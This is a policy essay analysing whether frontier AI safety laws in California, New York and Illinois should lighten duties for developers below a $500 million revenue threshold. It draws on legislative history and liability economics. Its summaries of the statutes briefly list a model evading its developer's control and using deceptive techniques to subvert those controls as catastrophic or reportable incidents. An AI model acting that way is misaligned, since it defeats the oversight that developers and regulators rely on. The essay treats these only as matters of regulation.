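# Should catastrophic-risk AI rules exempt developers by firm size?

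## How frontier AI laws decide which developers they cover

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They aim to prevent disasters such as a mass-casualty attack or a system escaping its developer's control. California enacted one in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. Congress has not, though its members introduced several bills in 2026. All three state laws classify developers by the computation used to develop a model and by the company's annual revenue. A company that exceeds the computation threshold but not the revenue threshold has only some of the duties.

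California's law came first and the other two take most of their wording from it, so this section starts with its enacted text. Lawmakers changed the bill's coverage twice in the summer before the governor signed it, and summaries from that summer describe rules that never took effect.

### Models, compute and thresholds

California's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, bases its definitions on the "foundation model", an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The models behind the well-known chatbots all meet this definition.

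Training such a model means repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters, or weights, to improve its outputs, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations involved, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The statute defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to do that many. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes. The threshold refers to total operations, not operations per second, though the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) at one point mistakenly wrote "floating-point operations per second" in its September analysis of the bill.

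A frontier developer is a person or firm that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing. The law therefore covers a developer from the start of the training run, well before any release. On a plain reading, a firm that makes modest changes to someone else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer, because it has not used that much computing itself.

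The 10^26 figure is a threshold, a measured value above which a legal duty begins. The statute adds a revenue threshold, under which a frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it.

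**Example: the same model under different owners**

Suppose a laboratory has raised $3 billion from investors, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and sold $40 million of subscriptions last year. It is a frontier developer but not a large one. None of its investors controls it, so their revenues are not counted with its own.

If a supermarket chain with $20 billion in annual sales buys a controlling stake in a frontier AI laboratory, the laboratory becomes a large frontier developer, even though its model, staff and safety practices have not changed.

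Revenue in this scheme is a proxy, apparently for a developer's resources, which are harder to measure. The statute directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition each year so that the upper tier covers "well-resourced frontier developers". Revenue is one sign of resources, and it can usually be established from a company's accounts. But it includes everything a company sells, whether or not AI was involved, and there is a delay before it affects a developer's status. A developer whose sales pass $500 million in March 2027 does not count as large until January 2028.

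### The harm these laws address

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in the statute. The risk must be both foreseeable and material, and it must be that a frontier developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will contribute materially to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

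- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form without a foundation model, from lawful federal government activity, and from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

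The definition does not refer to the developer's size. Fifty deaths count the same whoever trained the model, so a revenue threshold in this kind of law needs a justification that one in a tax code does not.

### What each tier must do

The heaviest duty, which applies only to large frontier developers, is to write a frontier AI framework describing how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability levels at which the developer would regard a model as potentially catastrophic, the precautions it takes at those levels, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company before releasing it. The California Legislature left the substance to the developer and set no safety standard that a model must meet. But a developer must comply with the framework it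 publishes, review it at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For a developer below the revenue threshold, the report covers seven items, none of which concerns catastrophic risk: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, its types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework.

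Incident reporting applies to both tiers on the same terms. A frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute recognizes four kinds of incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to model weights that results in death or injury
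- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can occur before somebody is hurt. A small frontier developer may therefore have no danger to report to the state until someone has been hurt, and SB 53 does not require it to test for dangerous capabilities before then.

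| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Transparency report at release | Seven basic facts | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Same |
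| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and none about compliance with the framework |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, and run an anonymous internal channel |
| Independent audit | No | No |
| Civil penalty in the Act's frontier AI chapter | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The exemption is therefore partial on paper, but the last row of the table shows that it is larger than the other rows suggest. The section on civil penalties applies only to large frontier developers. A small frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but the chapter that creates the reporting duty sets no fine for it.

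Whistleblower protection is different because employees can enforce it themselves. A frontier developer of any size may not silence or punish a covered employee who reports a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues and wins may recover legal fees, and a court can order retaliation to stop while the case is pending. The employee need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way regardless. The protections also cover reports of danger from any of the developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Their weakness is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a small laboratory may have very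 few such employees.

### How the revenue line arose

California's first attempt, SB 1047, based coverage on the model rather than the developer's finances. The bill, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have covered models that both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A startup with no sales would have had to meet every requirement if it trained such a model. The requirements were also far heavier than those of SB 53. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training began, the ability to shut a model down completely, and outside auditors, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

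Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing in part that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its report in June 2025.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first had a single tier, with compute as the only test. As of July 8, 2025, anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations was a "large developer" and had to meet all of the bill's requirements. A revenue test was added eight days later. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained in its July analysis that Wiener had agreed to add a threshold of $100 million in annual gross revenue to avoid overburdening smaller startups.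 The committee took the number from a transparency proposal that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published on July 7.

The committee presented the use of revenue as a response to the Working Group, which had called training compute an imperfect measure and suggested using it, if at all, as a first filter to pick out developers for closer scrutiny. That passage does support looking beyond compute. But the same report also advised against "customary developer-level metrics" that ignore the specifics of the AI industry. Total revenue is a customary metric of this kind, and the report gave no reason to use it.

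Amendments in early September narrowed the bill again to address opposition concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also added the lower tier, which extended the basic duties to frontier developers with revenue below $100 million. The July version would have exempted those developers entirely. Frontier developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million would have faced all of the bill's requirements under the July version, but have only the basic duties under the final law.

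Industry was divided over the size threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, which opposed the bill unless it was amended, argued that it should "focus on model risk, not developer size". Anthropic supported the bill and praised its exemptions for smaller companies, which it considered less likely to develop powerful models. The trade groups' letter also described the September text as covering frontier models only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue, but the text also included a lower tier for developers with less revenue.

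In the findings at the start of the Act, the legislature said it wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This is a somewhat weak reason for a revenue threshold, because a company behind the frontier would ordinarily be exempt under the compute threshold already. The revenue threshold makes a difference only for companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. In a statement on the July draft, Wiener described companies at that level as "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on training.

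In the legislature's defense, a fixed compute threshold does not keep pace with the frontier. The committee cited a projection that some models in 2026 would use roughly 100 times the training compute of 2023, so a developer that has only just crossed 10^26 operations may by now be some way behind the leaders. The revenue threshold could do what the finding describes for such a company, but not for a new laboratory with very large funding and a model that matches the best.

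The legislature also found that foundation models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary. The July draft assigned the Attorney General to update the definitions by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and its first assessment is due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, how simple the test is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

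### New York and Illinois

New York also started from a cost test. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that replaced much of the text with California's. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition of a large frontier developer, which is one with more than $500 million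 in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue. Like California's law, it places more duties on large developers, though it makes an exception for universities' academic research. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but only large ones must file a disclosure statement identifying their owners and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. Only large developers face civil penalties, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

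Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two thresholds, and in the engrossed text of the bill the 72-hour deadline and the penalties match New York's. Illinois also added an annual audit requirement for large frontier developers, which exempts frontier developers below $500 million. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require such audits.

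The three laws are probably similar by design. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, writes that they appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory template. As a result, the $500 million threshold, which California's lawmakers settled on in a late round of concessions, now determines much more than it did when they chose it. In California, it determines whether a developer must produce a detailed safety framework or only a basic report. In New York, it also determines which developers must register and pay, and in Illinois, which must be audited. If other states copy the template, each duty they add for large developers will widen the gap between what is required of a company just above the threshold and one just below it.

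The European Union's AI Act by default treats a model as posing systemic risk once its training compute reaches 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The regulator can also consider other evidence, such as capability tests and the number of users.

### The question and the three positions

The dispute is over whether developers that have trained a frontier model but fall below the size threshold should owe the public the same precautions as companies with comparable models and billions in sales. The clearest case is the pre-revenue lab, which has raised a great deal of money but so far sells little or nothing.

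One position is that the rules should cover developers of any size, because the danger lies in the model, and anyone able to train one can afford to write a safety framework and follow it. Defenders of a size-based exemption reply that full duties would be hardest on the firms least able to meet them and would protect incumbents from competition, for little gain in safety. Others would keep a size threshold but base it on what a firm spends on AI research, development or computing (an AI spending trigger) instead of on revenue. Under that rule, a laboratory with $3 billion from investors and only $40 million in sales could count as large, as could one that had not yet sold anything.

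## The case for full duties on any developer of a frontier model

Supporters of this position would remove the revenue threshold and apply the heavier tier of duties to anyone who trains a frontier model, including a laboratory with no sales.

### From the danger of the model to the duty of the developer

How much harm a model can do depends on its capabilities and the safeguards around it. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous if anyone can obtain that guidance, but much less so if the developer has trained it to refuse, monitors for misuse and protects the weights from theft. SB 53 rests on the same reasoning, as its enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that advanced systems could have catastrophic capabilities unless developers build them with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution".

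A developer's sales don't determine what its model can do or how well it is safeguarded. If two laboratories train the same model on the same data, both models will have the same capabilities, even if one laboratory has 100 million subscribers and the other has none. Safeguards cost money, so revenue could matter indirectly, but then the developer with less revenue would be the more worrying one.

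When a rule is justified by catastrophic risk, that justification therefore gives no reason to exempt developers below a revenue threshold. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to Governor Newsom's expert group, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) attribute the special challenges of foundation models to the models themselves, "not their creators (who vary considerably)". They wanted a threshold to be clear, measurable and correlated with the risk the policy addresses.

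A revenue threshold could still be justified by something other than risk, such as compliance costs or the effect on competition. But its defenders would have to show that these burdens outweigh the protection the public gives up, rather than assume that a small developer's model is safer.

### What a size threshold is for

The expert group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), supports much of this reasoning. It describes thresholds based on the developer (such as headcount), the cost of the model (such as training compute), the model itself (such as test results) and its impact (such as the number of users). It advises lawmakers to start with whichever matches the purpose of the rule. A law meant to encourage startups can exempt them by headcount or revenue, but one meant to prevent the misuse of dangerous capabilities should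 sort developers by how their models perform in tests for those capabilities. SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes, but it uses a revenue threshold, which suits a law for encouraging startups.

A firm's size is a sensible test for regulation when size is part of the hazard. The report mentions that US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve as "systemically important" institutions. Because these banks are so large, the failure of one can damage the rest of the financial system. But a model's ability to help with a biological weapon does not depend on its developer's sales.

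Bommasani and colleagues concluded that generic developer-level thresholds seem "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape", mainly because small organizations can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. They added that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as headcount, and that company-wide measures can catch huge firms in other industries that are only exploring AI.

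These reasons do not all count equally against SB 53. The compute threshold already excludes a retailer that is only exploring AI, because it will not have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Headcount also differs from revenue, since a company with few employees can have very large sales. The point about small organizations does apply, because a revenue line exempts them. However, the report took no position on any bill and advised against using compute alone. It therefore supports removing the revenue line more clearly than it supports the compute-only rule that would remain.

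In *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written shortly before the final votes on the bill, technology policy analyst Neil Chilson argued that the bill's exemption for smaller developers contradicts its own rationale. If the danger comes from a model's capabilities, he argued, the model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". He attributed the exemption to Senator Wiener's coalition-building and advised firms that rely on it to expect it to narrow or disappear.

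But Chilson opposes these duties for firms of every size. In the same post, Chilson writes that the risks are small, that the law is unlikely to reduce them much, and that its costs exceed its benefits. A legislature could remove the inconsistency by covering small developers or by exempting large ones, so the argument is a reason for full coverage only if one already thinks the duties are worthwhile.

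The charge of inconsistency is also slightly overstated. A legislature can try to prevent catastrophes and still decide that some protection costs too much, and SB 53's findings mention both safety and the burden on smaller companies. Chilson accepts that there is a practical case for the exemption. The objection is still right that this case has to rest on cost, because the revenue threshold does not separate dangerous models from safe ones.

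### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

So far the argument has treated large and small developers as equally careful, but there is an economic reason to expect less care from a developer with less to lose.

Even without safety rules, a company has a reason to prevent accidents, because a court can make it pay for them. That reason weakens when the damage exceeds everything the company owns, a position lawyers call judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because $30,000 is the most they can lose. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely.

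In Shavell's model, a firm spends *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, though by less with each additional dollar. An accident causes a loss of *L*. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the expected loss. A firm that must pay for any accident it causes, but has assets *y* smaller than *L* and cares only about its average financial result, minimizes *x + p(x)y* instead. It therefore takes too little care, and none at all if its assets are low enough.

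Suppose that a frontier developer's model could cause $10 billion of harm, and that a precaution costing $200,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of this from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. That reduction of 1 in 20,000, multiplied by $10 billion, is worth $500,000 a year to society, so the developer ought to take the precaution. But the same reduction is worth only $50,000 a year to a developer with $1 billion to lose, so it is $150,000 a year better off without the precaution.

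| What the developer has to lose | Yearly value of the precaution to the developer | Does it pay to spend $200,000? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5,000 | No |
| $1 billion | $50,000 | No |
| $4 billion | $200,000 | Breaks even |
| $10 billion | $500,000 | Yes |

The table is based on strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and Shavell found that this makes the problem less severe. If courts regard this precaution as reasonable care, a developer that takes it escapes liability. It saves its whole expected payment, 1 in 10,000 of what it has to lose, so the break-even point drops from $4 billion to $2 billion. The developer with $1 billion would still not take the precaution. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that the comparison between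 the two rules depends on whether care costs money, but the precaution's $200,000 cost is too small a part of the developer's $1 billion to change the result here.

Developers vary in how well they fit this description. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asked which of them could withstand a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many startups plausibly could not on their finances in mid-2025, when Mistral had annualized revenue of about $30 million and Cohere about $100 million. xAI's revenue was about the same as Cohere's, but Trout considered it much less judgment-proof than that suggested. It had Elon Musk's backing and a supercomputer whose chips were worth roughly $4 billion, if xAI owned them. A developer's ability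 to pay depends on its assets and whether its investors would add to them, and revenue is a rough guide to both.

Trout also doubts that this is the industry's main problem. Shavell's model ignores future profits and a founder's non-financial losses in a bankruptcy. Trout does not expect Musk or OpenAI's Sam Altman to behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against a major accident. Trout gives at least as much weight to other pressures, including the race for market share and overconfidence in a young industry with many venture-backed startups. The example above may therefore overstate how much a developer's limited assets affect its care. But the pressures Trout describes are also reasons for safety rules, and they all affect small developers too.

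One of the remedies Shavell considered is to require every firm in a hazardous activity to hold a minimum level of assets. This would shut out some firms that should be allowed to operate, a drawback Shavell raised again in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). Direct safety regulation lets those firms operate but makes them take the precaution, however little they have to lose. Its weakness is that the regulator must know which precautions to require.

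SB 53 does not require any particular precaution, so extending its full duties to small developers would be only a partial remedy. A developer could leave the $200,000 precaution out of its framework, although outsiders could then see that it was missing. If the developer promised the precaution and skipped it, it would risk a penalty of up to $1 million. Skipping it would save $150,000 a year, so the maximum penalty would deter the developer if the yearly chance of having to pay it was above 15%. But the developers with the least to lose in a lawsuit are often below the revenue line, where the penalty does not apply.

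### Outsourced work and internal use

A revenue threshold may also change who does the risky work. Chilson warns that such thresholds can favor large buyers that outsource a regulated activity to smaller, exempt firms. A company that licenses another firm's frontier model does not have a frontier developer's duties under SB 53, and Chilson expects licensing to become the usual arrangement for large companies outside the AI industry.

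If such a company wanted a new model without the duties, it could pay an independent laboratory to train one, or fund the training by taking a minority stake. As long as it did not control the laboratory, neither its own revenue nor the money it invested would count toward the laboratory's $500 million revenue threshold. Payments for the finished model would count, but not until the following year. Chilson describes outsourcing as a general effect of thresholds and gives no AI example. Most companies that license a model will do so because training one is expensive and difficult, not to avoid the duties.

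Internal use provides a stronger argument, because a model can do harm before its developer has sold anything. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that developers will deploy their most advanced future systems internally first. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers already use highly capable models internally to automate AI research.

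*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains how using a model inside the company differs from selling access to the public. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. The model may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start new training runs. An employee could direct it toward a harmful goal, deliberately or through careless instructions. There are also no customers or outside researchers to notice a problem. In its July 2025 analysis of SB 53, a committee of the California Legislature also warned that the most serious risks "may emerge well before deployment".

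SB 53's duties on small developers hardly apply to internal use. The law requires a transparency report only when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. A small laboratory that uses its model only internally does not have to publish even the seven basic facts, and it is exempt from sending the state summaries of internal risks.

Kwon and Casper add that California has no registration requirement to help it identify the developers it regulates, and New York's requirement covers only large developers. A pre-revenue lab in California could therefore use a frontier model in its own research for years without the state learning that the model existed.

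Applying the internal-use duties to every frontier developer would close only part of this gap. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the review of risks before the developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper note that the law does not define "extensively." The state also receives summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way to check them. Still, the state would learn from even an unverified summary that a developer had a frontier model and was using it.

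### Reach, and duties that suit only large firms

The argument from capability leaves out how widely people use a model. Bommasani and colleagues argue that training compute is a poor predictor of risk partly because it does not measure use. Some laws base their thresholds on how many people use a service. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, places greater scrutiny on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

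Suppose one user in 10 million would try to use a model to build a weapon. A model with 500 million users would have about 50 such users, while a model with 1 million would probably have none. A small laboratory may also be unable to run as many copies of its model at once, which would limit what the model could do if it acted against its developer's wishes.

This difference is probably large for misuse by customers. It is a weaker argument for a revenue threshold, because a free service can have many users and almost no sales. A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, no longer controls how many copies exist. Someone planning an attack may also look for the model with the weakest safeguards, even if few other people use it. Thieves can steal the weights of a model that has no customers, and a pre-revenue lab with billions of dollars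 from investors can afford to run many copies. A legislature that wants to account for reach would do better to count users or computing capacity.

Some duties also make more sense in a large organization. Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to developer-level thresholds "at present". But they also recommend that lawmakers consider carve-outs for small businesses, and tiers that might require a smaller developer to report certain information but not to perform the same evaluations as a large one. They suggest that limiting innovation is less of a concern in frontier development, where a few large developers receive large and stable investments, than in fields where many small startups are trying out new uses of AI.

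SB 53's requirement for an anonymous reporting channel would be hard to apply to a very small firm. In a laboratory with only two employees responsible for safety risks, managers could easily guess who had used the channel. A channel run by someone outside the company would probably protect those employees better.

The same objection does not apply to testing for dangerous capabilities, securing model weights or assessing the risks of internal use. A developer with 30 employees has as much reason to protect a frontier model's weights as one with 30,000. The position is therefore easiest to defend if duties that arise from the model apply to every frontier developer, while duties about a company's internal organization vary with its size.

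## The case for lighter duties on small developers

Some of SB 53's strongest supporters wanted to exempt startups from most of the bill. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* described it as applying "only to a small number of well-resourced companies". At that point, only the compute threshold excluded startups.

The bill had both thresholds by the last committee hearing, in September. In CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Assemblymember Diane Dixon worried about dangerous actors with revenue below $500 million. Wiener replied that the bill should not "place the same obligations on startups that we're placing on say a Google". He said that startups might not have the same resources and that the bill struck a balance by giving them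 simpler obligations.

### Why a16z prefers revenue

The fullest argument for a revenue threshold comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups such a threshold could exempt. Appenzeller, an investing partner at the firm, and Perault, its head of AI policy, argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (2025) that lawmakers who want to spare "Little Tech" keep choosing measures that fail to do so.

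They argue that a model's training cost is hard to define because more than one company may contribute to it. One company may do the pre-training, in which a model learns general abilities from a very large data set, and another may fine-tune the result on selected examples. If a startup spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that cost another company $40 million, it is unclear whether the startup's model cost $10 million or $50 million. Their most extreme example is a small model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on examples from a larger DeepSeek model. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, but that the total would be closer to $1 billion if it included all the related research at both companies. A $100 million threshold could cover or exempt that model, depending on which costs a regulator counted.

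They also object that a compute threshold goes out of date. Appenzeller called any fixed number "just a time bomb" in a later a16z conversation, *What Counts as an AI Startup?* Appenzeller said Nvidia's H100 chip performs about four quadrillion operations per second, roughly a thousand times as many as AI chips a decade earlier. At that speed, one H100 would need about 790 years to perform 10^26 operations. Another thousandfold improvement would cut this to less than ten months, and a hobbyist might then be able to cross the threshold. Appenzeller conceded that inflation also erodes a revenue threshold, but much more slowly.

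They think revenue shows that a company has a product in use and money to spend on lawyers and auditors. They did not settle on a figure, but their essay criticizes a $5 million threshold proposed in Colorado as too low and suggests that the $100 billion threshold in a Texas proposal would probably separate startups from large companies. The Texas threshold would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. After SB 53 passed, Appenzeller said that most companies with about $500 million in revenue are organized enough to cope with compliance. One exception was a company that had reached that annual rate after about 15 months of sales, with only tens of employees. Perault worried that such a company would have the same duties as Google, although SB 53 would put it in the upper tier only if it had also trained a frontier model.

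These objections are stronger against the cost tests in SB 1047 and New York's original bill than against SB 53. Appenzeller says the average a16z portfolio startup that develops its own model builds on an existing one. SB 53 does not cover such a startup if it adds only a modest amount of computing. The essay's test of a threshold is how well it separates small companies from large ones, not safe models from dangerous ones.

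### Compliance costs and competition

The case for sparing small developers combines several arguments that need different evidence. The most familiar argument is about fixed costs. In *Does Size Matter?* (2004), Bradford imagines a rule that limits how high basketball shoes let players jump. Every manufacturer has to read the rule and redesign its shoes, whether it sells a thousand pairs or a million, and only the cost of extra materials rises with sales.

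Writing a frontier AI framework is mostly a fixed cost. If it cost $2 million a year, that would be 20% of revenue for a developer with $10 million in sales and 0.02% for one with $10 billion. Bradford's review of compliance studies found this pattern for many regulations.

Comparing costs with revenue can overstate the burden on a frontier developer, however. The same $2 million is less than 0.1% of the funds of a laboratory that has raised $3 billion. Appenzeller's concern is partly about staff time. Some of the startups he works with have about seven employees, mostly computer scientists with no legal background, and writing an impact report would slow them down considerably. They could pay an outside firm to write it, but their researchers would still have to explain the model and its risks.

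The second argument is that costly rules protect incumbents. Appenzeller and Perault predict a more concentrated market with fewer choices for consumers, because a large company can assign a legal team to a new rule and a startup cannot. Appenzeller also argues that today's leading technology companies, apart from Microsoft, were startups or did not exist 20 years ago. That is wrong about Google and Amazon, which had billions of dollars in annual sales in 2005, far above SB 53's revenue threshold. But both had been small within the previous decade, so the general point still holds.

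Some evidence from other industries supports lighter duties on small firms. In *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards used nearly five decades of US federal rules and found that small firms seem to cope less well when the number of restrictions on their industry grows. But they studied the accumulation of rules across whole industries, so their finding is weak evidence of how a single disclosure law would affect a few AI laboratories.

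### Scarce attention and distance from the frontier

Regulators also have limited time and expertise. If a state office has only a few people who can judge an AI safety framework, they may prevent more harm by concentrating on the developers with the most users and the most advanced models. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* similarly warns that the quarterly summaries large developers must file, even when nothing has changed, could become "bureaucratic sludge that buries insights into true risks" unless the state analyzes them properly.

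This would be a good reason not to collect reports from thousands of small software companies, but it is weaker for frontier developers. Wiener told the committee that only a limited number of laboratories can afford to train frontier models, so including the small ones would add few reports. The office could also exempt no one, read the largest developers' reports first, and consult the others if a problem arose. Bradford cites the legal scholar Richard Pierce's observation that agencies already devote a disproportionate share of enforcement to larger firms.

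The remaining argument is that small developers have so far been behind the frontier. At the hearing, Wiener said that companies with at least $500 million in revenue are the ones "typically deploying these massive models". If so, a revenue threshold reduces safety only slightly, because few developers below it have a model that could cause a catastrophe.

a16z's argument for exemptions depends partly on startups becoming able to compete at the frontier. Perault said that they should be able to, and Appenzeller said that some small teams raise more than $100 million and that some startups have spent that much on training within their first year. A lab can also raise billions before it has a product, as Safe Superintelligence did. As startups become more successful at the frontier, their size becomes a less reliable indicator of how dangerous their models are.

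According to the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Wiener's July draft would have required the Attorney General to promptly send the legislature a proposal if the office found that less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. The office could not have extended the duties to those developers without a new law.

### When an exemption is efficient

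Economists call lighter rules for smaller firms regulatory tiering. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, modeled a regulator that taxes firms for the harm they cause, where collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money. They found that when compliance is proportionally cheaper for larger firms, tiered rules can in some circumstances make some people better off than uniform rules would, without making anyone worse off.

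Bradford offers a simpler way to calculate where an exemption should end. Suppose a rule costs a firm a fixed amount *F*, plus *a* for every dollar of output, and prevents *b* of harm for every dollar of output. The rule costs more than it is worth for a firm with output *S* if *F + aS > bS*. If *b* is greater than *a*, an efficient exemption therefore covers firms with output below *F/(b − a)*.

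**Example: a $2 million rule**

If a rule costs every firm $2 million a year regardless of output and prevents harm worth 1% of output, it should exempt firms with output below $200 million ($2 million divided by 0.01). If it instead prevents a flat $5 million of harm at every firm, there should be no exemption.

| Firm's annual output | Net benefit if the rule prevents harm worth 1% of output | Net benefit if the rule prevents $5 million of harm |
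|---|---|---|
| $10 million | −$1.9 million | $3 million |
| $50 million | −$1.5 million | $3 million |
| $200 million | 0 | $3 million |
| $1 billion | $8 million | $3 million |

A fixed $2 million compliance cost is much harder on a $10 million firm than on a $1 billion firm. But if the rule prevents $5 million of harm at every firm, regardless of size, exempting the smaller firm saves $2 million and allows $5 million of harm. If the rule prevented only $1 million of harm at every firm, it would not be worth applying to any of them. A fixed compliance cost therefore supports exempting small firms only if the harm the rule prevents grows with firm size.

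Bradford concluded that some exemption for small firms is always efficient when a rule has fixed costs, leaving aside the cost of running the exemption. The conclusion depends on the assumption that a rule's benefits fall to zero as firm size does. That assumption is reasonable for a minimum wage, which has no effect at a firm with no employees, but less reasonable for a safety rule on frontier models.

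Probably only part of the harm from frontier models grows with revenue, because misuse by customers rises with use but theft and loss of control do not depend on sales. If the rule in the example prevented harm equal to $1.5 million plus 1% of output at each firm, the exemption should end at $50 million instead of $200 million. If the fixed amount were $2 million, no firm should be exempt. Defenders of a revenue threshold would therefore need to show that most of the harm grows with revenue, but neither a16z nor the bill's supporters provided an estimate.

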